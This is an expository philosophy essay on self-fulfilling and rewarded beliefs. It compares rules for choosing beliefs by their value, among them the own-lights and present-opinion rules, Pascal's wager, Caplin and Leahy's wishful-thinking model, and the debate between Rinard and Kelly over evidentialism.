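# Beliefs that are true or rewarded because they are believed, and the problem of choosing beliefs by their value

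## How a belief can affect its own truth

A self-fulfilling belief is true because somebody holds it. Most beliefs do not affect the facts they are about. Jupiter, for example, has rings whether or not anyone believes it does. Self-fulfilling beliefs are a topic in both epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what people ought to believe, and decision theory, the study of rational choice. They matter to decision theory because someone who knows that a belief will make itself true partly chooses how the world will be by choosing whether to hold it.

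An everyday example is the placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Suppose that a sugar pill cures headaches in every patient who expects it to and in nobody else. (Real placebo effects are weaker and less regular, but this simplified case is easier to reason about.) A patient who takes the pill expecting it to work is right, and so is a patient who is sure it will do nothing, because each patient's belief determines whether the headache goes away.

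An extreme example would be a god who grants eternal bliss to exactly those people who believe they will receive it. The structure is the same as with the pill, but the stakes have no upper limit. This resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God because of what the believer stands to win. But unlike the belief in God in Pascal's wager, the belief in this example makes itself true.

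### Credence, expected utility and the dependence function

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Credences have to be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a reader who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. This is irrational because anyone who wrote more than six novels also wrote more than five.

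Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, a ticket with a 0.3 chance of 100 units of utility and a 0.7 chance of none has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The dependence function *f* gives the chance *f*(*c*) that a proposition is true when a person's credence in it is *c*. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a mind reader who measures a person's credence in a proposition A and then sets the chance of A to *f*(*c*), where the person knows what *f* is. A weaker sugar pill might have *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*. A patient with a credence of 0.9 in recovery then has a 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74 chance of recovering, so she is overconfident. A patient with a credence of 0.1 has a 0.26 chance, so she is too pessimistic.

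At a credence of 0.5, the chance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which equals the credence. A credence with *f*(*c*) = *c* is a fixed point, and it is correct if held. Reaber argues that a rational person's credence has to be a fixed point, assuming she knows her own credence and what time it is. If she knows that her credence is 0.9 and that having it makes the chance 0.74, then 0.9 is wrong by her own judgment.

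When belief has no influence, *f* is flat. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever anybody thinks, the only fixed point is 0.3, and the requirement is the familiar one of matching credence to chance. Suppose, by contrast, that the strict pill from the beginning is certain to work if the patient's credence that it will work is at least one half, and certain to fail otherwise. Then 0 and 1 are both fixed points, and the patient would be correct at either.

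A belief can also make itself false. Reaber's example is a student who is about to ask his classmate Laila on a date and thinks that she can tell from his manner whether he expects a yes. His belief that she will accept is self-fulfilling if she will say yes exactly when he expects it. If she will say yes exactly when he doesn't expect it, the belief is self-undermining, meaning that it is false because he holds it. Refraining from the belief doesn't help, because he then knows that she will accept but fails to believe it. In the graded version, *f* is 1 below one half and 0 from one half upward, so it has no fixed point, which is possible only because *f* jumps.

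### Reward, self-fulfilment and self-reference

People can easily confuse a rewarded belief, which brings a benefit when held whether or not it is true, with a belief that makes itself true. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, compares two offers. In the first, someone pays a million dollars to anyone who believes that pigs can fly. The belief is rewarded but remains false. In the second, someone pays a million dollars to anyone who believes that they will be a millionaire. Here the payment makes the belief true.

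A self-referential belief sentence is about whether the speaker believes it, so believing it determines whether it is true, without any payer, pill or mind reader. Anyone who believes "I believe this sentence" makes it true, and anyone who believes "I do not believe this sentence" makes it false.

The table gives the truth value and the payoff in each case. Disbelieving a sentence means believing it is false. The person has no other way of getting a million dollars.

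| Sentence | Truth if she believes it | Payoff if she believes it | Truth if she disbelieves it | Payoff if she disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pigs can fly" (a million for believing it) | False | $1,000,000 | False | $0 |
| "I will be a millionaire" (a million for believing it) | True | $1,000,000 | False | $0 |
| "I believe this sentence" | True | $0 | False | $0 |
| "I do not believe this sentence" | False | $0 | True | $0 |

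Someone who takes money to believe that pigs fly ends up with a false belief, held against all her evidence. This is the usual objection to believing for profit, but it doesn't apply to the millionaire, who ends up with both a true belief and the money. She would also have been right if she had disbelieved, but she wouldn't have received the money.

A person who considers "I believe this sentence" will be right whether she accepts or rejects it. Nothing is at stake, so neither truth nor profit gives her a reason to prefer either. With "I do not believe this sentence", both accepting and rejecting it would make her wrong. She can avoid error by suspending judgment, but then the sentence is true. She is well placed to notice this, and if she then accepts the sentence, it becomes false.

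A belief can fit more than one of these categories. The millionaire's belief is rewarded as well as self-fulfilling. "I believe this sentence" is self-fulfilling as well as self-referential, and anyone could offer a prize for believing it. The labels mark separate questions about a case: what holding the belief brings, whether holding it changes whether it is true, and, if so, whether it does this through some cause in the world or through the meaning of the words. A rule for choosing beliefs can handle one of these questions correctly and fail on another.

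### What makes a belief self-fulfilling

Antill defines a belief in a proposition *p* as self-fulfilling for a person in a context just in case, if that person believes *p* in that context, then *p* is true, and is true because the person believes it. Both the person and the context matter. One tennis player's belief that she will win may help her win, while the same belief does nothing for her opponent. It may also do nothing for her if she holds it some hours before the match but not during it.

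The definition of a self-fulfilling belief needs the phrase "in virtue of" because the fact must depend on the belief. Antill points out that the simpler conditional "if I believed *p*, *p* would be true" doesn't specify what depends on what. For example, a careful man might form beliefs about the weather only by looking out of the window. If he believed that it was raining, it would be raining, so the conditional holds. But his belief isn't self-fulfilling, because it depends on the weather and doesn't make it rain.

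The dependence function handles the man at the window correctly. The chance of rain is the same whatever his credence, so *f* is flat. But the function doesn't always agree with Antill's definition. Suppose the woman with the millionaire's offer is so good at business that she would have made her million anyway. Antill still counts her belief as self-fulfilling, because it would have been enough by itself, even though *f* is flat at 1, which indicates no influence. Antill mostly sets such cases aside and assumes that the belief is necessary for the fact as well as sufficient.

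Reaber also describes Newcombian feedback, named after Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor. Such a predictor might have foreseen a person's credence in A, a proposition about the past, and set the chance of A accordingly. Her credence now cannot affect the past, but Reaber thinks, with some caution, that it should still be a fixed point. If he is right, the demand for a fixed point applies to more than just beliefs that bring about their own truth.

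Antill also reserves the term "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that are enough to make themselves true. If believing in a recovery only raises its odds, the belief is partly self-fulfilling, like that of the patient with *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*. Most everyday cases are of this kind, and the dependence function describes them better because it shows how much the belief raises the odds.

Some philosophers doubt that a state which makes itself true can be a belief. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and a state that the world comes to fit seems more like a wish or an intention. Antill answers with an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought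 margarine, the mistake is in the record.

On this account, something is a belief if any mismatch with the facts is a mistake in the belief, as it is in the detective's record. This can hold even when the belief produces the fact that makes it true. If a patient believes that she will recover and then doesn't, her belief was false, but her body made no error. That seems the right answer to the doubt as stated. An opponent can still insist that a belief must respond to a fact that was there before it, but that adds a requirement, and people's beliefs are themselves part of the world they have beliefs about.

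These beliefs are odd because neither accepting nor rejecting them would be a mistake, as with the millionaire's offer. Believing that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be a mistake either, but disbelieving it is.

A belief can make itself true in different ways. Confidence may steady a player's hand. Other people may also respond to signs of the belief. Antill mentions a hungry child whose expectation of being fed prompts a parent to feed her, and pupils whose results come to match their teachers' expectations. The pupils' case resembles, on a smaller scale, the public forecasts that sociologists call self-fulfilling prophecies. In the science-fiction cases, a brain scanner links the belief to the fact. "I believe this sentence" involves no causal chain, because the sentence describes having that very belief.

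### James's mountaineer

The best-known early example comes from *Is Life Worth Living?*, an 1890s address by the American philosopher and psychologist William James. A climber has got himself into a place where the only way out is a terrible leap. If he trusts that he can make it, his trust steadies his feet and he gets across. If he mistrusts himself and dwells on scientific warnings against believing without proof, he hesitates until he is trembling, jumps in despair and falls. James says that if you refuse to believe, "you shall indeed be right, for you shall irretrievably perish", and that if you believe, you will also be right, because you will survive. He concludes that the climber should believe what his needs require.

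James's argument is hard to resist if we accept his assumption that the climber will make the leap if he trusts himself and fall if he doesn't. Both attitudes would then be correct, so the climber can't choose between them by their truth and may as well choose the one that keeps him alive. This works only because nerve is all he needs to get across. If the gap were thirty metres wide, his belief that he could jump it would be false, and he would die despite believing it.

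When belief comes in degrees, the safest belief may no longer be the correct one. Suppose that a climber who is certain of failing still succeeds one time in five, that one who is certain of success succeeds nine times in ten, and that the chance rises linearly in between, so that *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.7*c*. The only fixed point, where the climber's credence equals his chance of success, is two thirds. A climber with that credence is correct, but he has a one in three chance of dying. Complete certainty cuts that chance to one in ten, but it is overconfident, since the leap sometimes fails even then. Following James's advice to believe what one needs then means giving up some accuracy, which it did not in his own version of the example.

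James then applied the lesson to whether life is worth living, arguing that how people meet their lives is part of what makes those lives good or bad. He may well be right. He was more hesitant about faith in an unseen spiritual world. Such a faith could give a person strength whether or not that world exists, which would make it a rewarded belief. James said only that "maybe" the faith could help make itself true, though he saw no reason why the unseen world's existence might not depend in part on people's response to it.

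### Rules for selecting beliefs

James's advice is a rough belief selection rule, which chooses beliefs by the value of holding them. That value may be practical, such as money or survival, or it may be closeness to the truth. *Occam alternatives*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, lists joking rivals to Occam's razor. One of them, "Pascal's Goldpan", is a blunt practical rule that makes the likelihood of a hypothesis proportional to the expected net utility of believing it.

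People might want a rule for choosing beliefs by their value because beliefs have consequences, so it is natural to ask which ones are worth having. Another reason is that in the self-fulfilling cases, evidence doesn't settle what to believe, as it ordinarily does. The woman with the millionaire's offer knows only that she will be rich if she believes she will be and not otherwise, which doesn't tell her whether she will be rich. Antill argues that her evidence is too thin to support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgment. Any reason for adopting one of these attitudes would then have to come from something other than evidence.

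None of this requires that people can believe things at will. Antill doubts that anyone could come to believe that pigs fly in exchange for money. But people can influence their beliefs indirectly, for example by choosing whom they spend time with or by undergoing hypnosis, and a rule can also be used to judge beliefs that nobody chose.

A reply to *Occam alternatives* raises the obvious objection to the Goldpan, that the utility of believing one can fly by jumping off a cliff and flapping one's arms depends on whether one can. Suppose flying has a utility of 1,000, death has a utility of −1,000, and flapping has one chance in a thousand of working. Acting on the belief then has an expected utility of 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 1,000 = −998. This calculation requires a probability that the belief is true, so judging beliefs by their usefulness cannot replace finding out what is true.

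This is right for cliffs and arms, but it assumes that the probability exists before anyone decides what to believe. A patient taking the strict sugar pill has no such probability to go by. The chance that the pill will work is 1 if she expects it to and 0 if she doesn't, and she is still trying to decide what to expect.

Ordinary decision theory, at least in its simplest textbook form, makes the same assumption. It sets out a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world, and gives each state the same probability in every row. When the options are beliefs, this assumes that the states of the world do not depend on what the agent believes. Her beliefs may change things by guiding her actions, but not directly.

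An example shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose recovery is worth 10 units to the patient, and a session with a hypnotist, which would make her expect a cure, is worth −1. The pill works only on those who expect it to, so the session gives her 10 − 1 = 9 and staying at home gives her 0. If she instead assumes that recovery has the same probability *q* either way, she calculates 10*q* − 1 for the session and 10*q* for staying at home, and wrongly concludes that staying at home is better by 1 whatever *q* is. Her mistake is to use a single value of *q*, when the probability of recovery is 1 if she goes to the session and 0 if she stays at home.

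A well-known theorem may fail for a similar reason. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s, was the first to prove that looking at free evidence never lowers a person's expected utility, provided that she expects to act on it sensibly. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in A and is offered an even-money bet of 10 units on it. If she bets without learning whether A is true, she expects to gain nothing. If she can find out first, she will bet only if A is true, so she expects to gain 5.

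Reaber now adds a mind reader who will kill her if her credence in A comes close to 0 or 1, and who offers to tell her whether A is true. The information is free and reliable, but she should refuse it if she values her life. One could protect the theorem by saying that evidence with such effects isn't really free, but Reaber finds it unclear how to define "cost-free" in a way that excludes this case without making the theorem trivial.

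## Choosing beliefs by their practical payoff

Ranking beliefs by expected utility requires first choosing which probabilities to use. A person deciding what to believe could score each candidate set of credences using the probabilities in that set, so a firm expectation of recovery is scored as if recovery were very likely. This is called the own-lights rule. She could instead use the present-opinion rule, which scores every candidate by what she currently thinks would happen if she held it. Both rules are more exact versions of James's advice to believe what one needs.

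### The own-lights rule

Let *w* be a possible world, meaning a complete way things might turn out. Let *c*(*w*) be a person's credence that *w* is the actual world, and *u*(*w*) the utility of *w*. The own-lights rule is to choose the credences that maximize the sum of *c*(*w*) × *u*(*w*) over all worlds.

Suppose a patient values a full recovery at 10 units, a partial recovery at 4, and no recovery at 0, and her credences in them are 0.2, 0.5, and 0.3. By those credences, her expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Shifting credence to a full recovery raises the sum until she is certain of it and expects 10. This happens in every case because a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it, and equals that number only when all the weight is on it. So the rule always puts credence 1 on the best world the person can imagine, or divides it among the best worlds if several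 tie.

This calculation doesn't include evidence, so a bad scan makes no difference to what the patient should believe. Being certain that she will recover may also lead her to make a much worse choice. Suppose her real chance of a full recovery is 0.3 without an operation and 0.9 with one, and the only other outcome is no recovery. A full recovery is worth 10 units to her, and the pain of the operation takes away 1. By the real chances, the operation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and refusing it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. But if she is certain of recovering either way, she expects 9 with the operation and 10 without it, so she refuses.

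If she followed the own-lights rule after taking the strict sugar pill, she would be certain of recovering, and her certainty would cure her. But this would be luck, because the rule would have made her just as certain of recovering if she had taken poison.

If the rule could choose only among fixed points, it would exclude the poison case. But *On decision-prediction fixed points* raises the worry that there are many self-confirming beliefs, perhaps a different set for each religion, and that choosing among them could lead to contradictory beliefs.

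### The present-opinion rule

The present-opinion rule takes its probabilities from what the patient thinks now, not from the beliefs under review. For each candidate belief, she estimates how likely each outcome would be if she held that belief, then works out the average utility. By this rule, she should expect the strict pill to work and shouldn't believe that she can fly by flapping her arms. Both answers are sensible and come from her own views about pills and cliffs.

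The present-opinion rule runs into trouble with rewarded beliefs. Suppose someone offers a farmer a million dollars to believe that pigs can fly, and the farmer expects the belief to cost him $2,000 in roofs for his sties. Under the rule, having the belief is worth $998,000 and not having it is worth nothing, so he should choose the belief, even though his present credence that pigs can fly is practically zero. His credence affects the result only if being wrong would cost him something, and here it would cost him just $2,000.

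The present-opinion rule also needs opinions to start from, even though it is supposed to select them. The farmer must believe that the offer is genuine before he can count the money as a benefit. If he should believe this only because the belief benefits him, he needs a further opinion about that benefit, and so on without end.

He could instead look for a set of beliefs which implies that holding it is best. But too many sets do this. Suppose Ann thinks that optimism speeds recovery, and that thinking so is good for her. Ben thinks that optimism makes people careless, and that his gloomy outlook keeps him safe. Each has the best outlook available, judged by their own beliefs.

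Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, accepts a circle of this kind. She considers the principle that a belief is rational for you if and only if it would be rational to believe that no alternative serves your ends better. This defines rational belief in terms of rational belief, but she points out that it still has content. It implies that if you believe something and also believe you would be better off without that belief, at least one of the two beliefs is irrational. She adds that most other theories of rational belief also face regresses and circles.

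That is fair, but Ann and Ben both pass this test. The principle can only expose a conflict among beliefs that someone already has. Anyone who uses the present-opinion rule must therefore get their first opinions from elsewhere, most obviously from evidence.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal's wager is the best-known application of the present-opinion rule. The textbook chapter *Why You Should Bet on God* presents it as a table of payoffs and notes that the Persian philosopher al-Ghazālī gave a similar argument in the eleventh century. The reader starts with a 50% credence that God exists. Heaven has infinite value, and the other numbers only rank the remaining outcomes, so that an atheist who is right has a slightly better life than a believer who is wrong.

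| | God exists (50%) | God doesn't exist (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | 2 | ∞ |
| Don't believe in God | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Lowering the probability of God's existence to 1% raises the expected utility of not believing to 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.98, but the expected utility of believing is still infinite, because 1% of infinity is infinity. Belief can have the higher expected utility even if heaven has a finite value. If heaven is worth *N* units, the expected utility of believing is 0.01*N* + 1.98, which is greater than 2.98 when *N* is more than 100.

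The probability that God exists is the same in both rows of the table, because nobody supposes that believing in God brings God into existence. Belief in God is a rewarded belief, like the farmer's belief about pigs, except that the believer doesn't know whether it is false.

The usual objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods. *Why You Should Bet on God* gives the Christian God and Zeus a 25% chance each, and assumes that each rewards only his own followers. Belief in either then has infinite expected utility, so the two religions tie, while not believing has an expected utility of 3. It argues that belief in some god is therefore still better than belief in none. But if there is any chance that a god exists who gives atheists an infinite reward, atheism also has infinite expected utility, and the wager gives no reason to prefer any of these options.

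Another objection, called "mixed strategies", is that nearly every way of life is as good as devout belief if judged by expected utility. Someone who tosses a coin and takes up religion only if it lands heads has an expected utility of at least 0.5 × ∞, which is still infinite. The expected utility is also infinite for someone who means to remain an atheist but has a small chance of converting.

Both problems come from treating half of infinity as equal to infinity. The philosopher Alexander Pruss avoids this by using a larger number system where infinite quantities follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so half an infinite payoff is worth less than the whole. In his example, *X* is the value of heaven and −*Y* is the value of hell, both infinite. A practising Christian has an expected payoff of 0.9*X* − 0.1*Y* if Christianity is true and 0.7*X* − 0.3*Y* if Islam is true. A practising Muslim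 has an expected payoff of 0.6*X* − 0.4*Y* if Christianity is true and 0.9*X* − 0.1*Y* if Islam is true.

Let *p* be the probability of Christianity and *q* the probability of Islam. Subtracting the Islam row from the Christianity row, and ignoring the finite payoffs, gives Christianity an advantage of (0.3*p* − 0.2*q*)(*X* + *Y*), which is positive whenever *p* is more than two thirds of *q*. This removes both the tie and the problem with the coin. But the answer now depends on how likely each religion is and how kindly each god treats followers of the other. Pascal's wager seemed to make such questions unnecessary, because any chance of heaven was supposed to be enough.

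### The heaven sentence

In Pascal's wager, the content of the belief is separate from the reward for holding it. A self-referential sentence can make the reward part of the belief's content. Let H be the sentence "if I believe this sentence, I go to heaven". Logic textbooks treat "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. On this reading, H is false only if I believe H and do not go to heaven.

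Suppose a woman believes H. She then meets the condition that H states, so H is true if she goes to heaven and false if she doesn't. But believing H does nothing to get her there.

Suppose instead that she disbelieves H. Then she doesn't believe it, so the first half of H is false, which is enough to make H true. Her disbelief is mistaken whatever happens to her after death. The table leaves out any other way of getting to heaven.

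| | Believing H really leads to heaven | Believing H leads to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She believes H | H is true and she goes to heaven | H is false and she gets nothing |
| She disbelieves H | H is true and she gets nothing | H is true and she gets nothing |

H can mislead a careful person. An undecided woman notices that she doesn't believe H, infers that H is true, and concludes that she ought to believe it. Her reasoning is correct until she acts on it. Once she believes H, her premise that she doesn't believe it is false, and H is true only if she will go to heaven. If she also knows that she believes H, she will infer that she is going to heaven, but her only ground will be the earlier argument, which no longer applies.

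In everyday speech, "if" usually implies a connection, so H means that believing it would get her into heaven. This reading changes the bottom right cell, because if believing H would lead to nothing, H is false and she is right to disbelieve it. Her belief then doesn't affect whether H is true, and H is an ordinary claim about how people get into heaven.

Under the own-lights rule, she should believe H on either reading, because the best world she can imagine is one where she believes H and goes to heaven. Under the present-opinion rule, she must consider how likely believing H is to lead to heaven. If she is sure that nobody rewards the belief, it has no value for her. If she gives the reward a one-in-a-million chance and counts heaven as infinitely good, she faces Pascal's wager and all its difficulties.

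### Sentences with ever larger rewards

The own-lights rule can fail to give any answer, as a constructed example shows. For each whole number *n*, let S*ₙ* be the sentence "I receive *n* units of good for believing this sentence". Nobody is actually offering anything, and a person can believe at most one of these sentences.

Someone who is certain of S₁ expects to receive 1 unit, and someone who is certain of S₁₀₀ expects to receive 100. For every sentence, being certain of the next one has a higher expected utility by the believer's own lights. The own-lights rule is to choose the belief with the highest expected utility, but there is no highest, so the rule doesn't select any belief.

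Capping utility doesn't necessarily help. If the reward in S*ₙ* were worth 100 − 100/*n* units to her, no sentence would be worth 100, but each would still be better than the one before. She might instead divide her credence, with one half on receiving 2 units, one quarter on 4, one eighth on 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. But if she started at 3 units and doubled from there, the total would also be infinite, so the rule would rank the two options equally. She could also settle for a sentence that is good enough, but the rule contains no standard for "good enough".

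The present-opinion rule handles the example as described, because the person choosing knows that nobody pays, so each sentence is worth 0 to her. If a benefactor really did pay *n* units for believing S*ₙ*, the rule would have no best answer either. But someone who could name any number and receive that many dollars would also have no best choice. The problem then lies in the offer, since no way of choosing could make the most of it.

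### A model with a cost for wishful thinking

Economists have used something close to the own-lights rule to describe how people form beliefs. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things and so have a motive to think them likely. This motive alone would lead people to believe whatever they liked, so the model adds a penalty that grows as beliefs move away from the evidence.

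Let *q*(*w*) be the probability that an impartial observer would give to the world *w*. For any given action, the agent chooses credences *c*(*w*) to maximise

Σ *c*(*w*)*u*(*w*) − (1/θ) Σ *c*(*w*) ln[*c*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)].

The first sum is expected utility by the agent's own lights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the agent agrees with the observer. The number θ measures how easily the agent can move her beliefs away from the observer's. If θ is zero, any departure carries an infinite penalty. If θ is infinite, there is no penalty and any beliefs are possible, which leaves the own-lights rule.

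At the best choice, the agent can't gain by moving a little credence from one world to another. A little more credence in *w* adds *u*(*w*) to her anticipated utility and (1/θ)(ln[*c*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)] + 1) to her cost, so the difference between these two amounts has to be the same for every world. Solving for the credences gives the model's main formula:

*c*(*w*) = *q*(*w*)e^(θ*u*(*w*)) / Σ *q*(*w*′)e^(θ*u*(*w*′)).

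The agent multiplies each world's probability by a factor that grows with that world's utility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two outcomes, one good and one bad, this multiplies the odds of the good one by e^*D*, where *D* is θ times the difference in utility between them.

Caplin and Leahy conclude that wishful thinking isn't magical thinking, because "Low probability events remain low probability". Whether this is true depends on the size of the prize. An observer's credence of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. With *D* = 2, the value in Caplin and Leahy's illustration, the odds become about 7.4 to 99, a credence of 6.9%. The table applies the same calculation to larger prizes.

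| *D* | Odds multiply by | An observer's 1% becomes | An observer's one in a million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | 99.8% |

So an agent who starts with a credence of 1% ends up above 50% once *D* passes about 4.6, and almost certain if the prize is large enough. Only a credence of exactly zero doesn't change. If the prize is heaven, and there is no limit on how good heaven is, the agent's credence can come as close to 1 as one likes, however little evidence there is. The cost makes credence under the own-lights rule rise more slowly as the stakes grow, but it still approaches 1.

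This matters less for the model's intended use. Caplin and Leahy have in mind decisions such as saving for retirement or buying a house, where the stakes are limited and the evidence leaves room for several views. They also accept that θ may be very small for something well understood, such as a fair coin. The habit they describe seems real. In a 1968 racetrack study they cite, bettors who had just placed their bets rated their horse's chances higher than bettors still waiting in line did.

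In one of their examples, this habit leads a person to put off a task she ought to do now. Doing it now costs 1. If she delays, she is equally likely to be free next period, when the task will cost 0.5, or busy, when it will end up costing 2. The expected cost of delay is therefore 1.25. But with θ = 1 she comes to believe that she has an 82% chance of being free, which lowers her anticipated cost to 0.77. Adding about 0.22 for the effort of distorting her beliefs brings the total to about 0.99, slightly less than the cost of acting now, so she delays.

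Earlier economic models resemble the present-opinion rule instead. In a 1982 model that Caplin and Leahy describe, a worker in a dangerous industry can reduce her fear by believing that accidents are unlikely, but she may then neglect her safety equipment. She uses the real probabilities of an accident to weigh the comfort against the danger, then acts on the comforting ones. Caplin and Leahy think this divides her into two selves, which is hard to sustain if she has to choose her beliefs repeatedly. Their own agent isn't divided in this way, but as a result, like the person with the unfinished task, she never takes into account how much her mistakes will actually harm her.

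The observer's probabilities in Caplin and Leahy's model also stay the same whatever the agent believes. This assumption fits the examples of houses and horses, where the agent's belief doesn't affect the outcome, but not the strict sugar pill, which works only if the patient believes it will.

### The case for practical reasons

Economists can describe people who believe what suits them without approving of it, but some philosophers do approve, at least in some cases. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal calls the view that practical considerations can be reasons for or against a belief "reasons pragmatism". Rinard defends an especially thorough version called Equal Treatment, which holds that beliefs are rational by the same standards as actions such as wearing a raincoat or mowing the lawn. On this view, if wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the highest expected value, then holding a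 belief is rational under the same condition.

In Rinard's opening example, someone receives a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. According to the book, people who spend time in nature, listen to music or believe in an afterlife tend to be happier. One button takes her to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite record, and the third makes her believe in an afterlife despite her strong evidence against it. Most people would call the belief irrational, but not the trip. Rinard asks why belief should be treated differently.

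Rinard has a good answer to the complaint that Equal Treatment permits wishful thinking. Wishful thinking means believing something because one wishes it were true, whereas Equal Treatment supports beliefs that it would be good to hold. Rinard wishes that she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but believing it would be disastrous. The example also shows how the two rules for choosing beliefs differ, since the own-lights rule would have her hold this belief and the present-opinion rule wouldn't.

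Equal Treatment can also explain why evidence usually matters. People generally do better by following the evidence because it leads them to true beliefs, which help them find the grocery store and choose the right insurance. Rinard compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in key. Singing in key is nearly always the right thing to do, but not if a tyrant threatens to torture the singer unless he sings out of key.

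On her view, if a trustworthy and powerful being promised bliss for everyone in return for your believing a contradiction, it would be rational to believe it. She accepts this strange consequence because, she argues, nobody sensible would put avoiding contradictions above everyone's happiness. This seems right about the choice, if the being can be trusted, but it doesn't settle whether the contradiction would then be rational to believe, or whether it would only be good to have been made to believe it.

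The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave practical value a smaller role in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). His first rule forbids believing a statement if some incompatible alternative is more credible. His second rule allows a belief that passes this test only if believing it has a higher expected utility than not believing it. The first rule forbids the farmer from believing that pigs can fly, even for a million dollars, because it is far more credible that they can't. It also forbids someone with a 1% credence in God from taking up Pascal's wager.

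Nozick's order of tests rules out the most obvious cases of rewarded false beliefs, and it explicitly requires a source of credibility other than utility. It helps less with the strict sugar pill, because neither "it will cure me" nor "it won't" is more credible until the patient forms an expectation, and then whichever one she expects becomes the more credible.

### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can make a belief rational. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, argues for this view by distinguishing between having a reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. A man may have excellent evidence that today will be a bad day but believe it only because he is gloomy by temperament. His evidence doesn't make his belief rational, because the belief isn't based on it. Kelly then argues that no belief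 is based on its usefulness, so usefulness can't make a belief rational either.

Kelly's main example is an agnostic who finds Pascal's wager convincing. As Pascal advised, she attends services, imitates believers and spends time with them, until she sincerely believes in God. Then a despot who persecutes believers comes to power. Believing is now against her interests, and she knows it, but she goes on believing. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to acquire the belief, she would have stopped trying. Kelly infers that her efforts were based on expected utility but the belief they produced was not.

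This is a good test of what a belief is based on, but it may show only that beliefs are slow to change. Suppose the agnostic had Rinard's machine, with one button for acquiring the belief and another for removing it. When the despot arrived, she would press the second button and the belief would be gone. Kelly could answer that the agnostic still bases only her decision to press the button on utility.

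But Kelly himself says that people can do something for a practical reason even when it takes intermediate steps. A parent who saves for years to send a child to university does send her there for a practical reason. So Kelly needs some other way to distinguish having a belief from sending a child to university. He suggests that, by the nature of belief, only evidence can be its basis, but admits that he isn't confident of this explanation. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Rinard, in *Equal Treatment for Belief*, argues that beliefs can be based on practical considerations.

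Kelly's view still leaves room for practical aims. He repeats an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which someone offers you a large sum to believe that the lights are on in your office. You can go there, switch them on, and believe it on perfect evidence. You could also investigate questions further only when the evidence so far is unwelcome. Over time, your beliefs would become more comfortable, though each would always fit the evidence you had.

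Kelly also allows that it can be rational to make yourself hold an irrational belief. Rinard objects that this makes it impossible to do everything you should. Suppose a pill would give you a helpful belief that your evidence doesn't support. On Kelly's view, as she reads it, you should take the pill and you shouldn't have the belief, but you can't do both. An evidentialist might reply that people sometimes have duties they can't jointly fulfil, for example if they promise Anna to come to a party and promise Lisa to stay away. Rinard answers that you should then do whatever is best and break one of the promises.

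Some evidentialists say instead that you should try to acquire the belief but shouldn't have it. You can meet both demands if you try and fail. Rinard objects with an example of two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has any evidence about this. Both captains try to believe it. Merriweather succeeds and saves everyone in his mine, while Bellwether fails and everyone in his mine dies. The evidentialists' view implies that only Bellwether did everything he should, because Merriweather ended up with a belief he shouldn't have.

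That verdict on the two men is clearly wrong if "should" means "should, all things considered". An evidentialist doesn't have to use the word that way. She can say that Merriweather did something splendid and that he now has a belief about the stars without evidence for it. Rinard allows this, provided that the lack of evidence doesn't by itself affect what he should have believed, all things considered.

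They still disagree about whether a lack of evidence counts even slightly against a belief once its other effects are known. Rinard, who used to be an evidentialist, thinks neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

Kelly and Rinard's disagreement makes less practical difference than one might expect. Both would say that it can be rational for a patient to see a hypnotist before taking the strict sugar pill. They also agree that her new expectation of recovery would be accurate, since it would cure her. The remaining question is whether she may form the expectation in advance, knowing that it will be true once she has it. Antill's "optimistic reasons" are meant for cases like this, which are neither wishful thinking nor quite belief for profit.

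### Worlds that punish a rule

A more general objection is that the search for a best rule is hopeless if the world can respond to people's thoughts. A commenter raises it in reply to *Knowledge is Freedom*, a forum post about decision theory. The post describes a world in which magic works for exactly the people who believe they can do it. People there should believe they can, and the post concludes that decision theory can't come after the theory of belief. The commenter replies that decision theory is meant for situations in which what happens to people depends on their decisions. If the world can also respond to their internal states, the commenter argues, every decision theory will fall short somewhere, since some world could penalise people simply for following it.

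The reply is correct that no rule does best in every possible world. For any rule, we can describe a world in which everyone who uses it loses 1,000 units and no one else loses anything. People who use a different rule will do better there.

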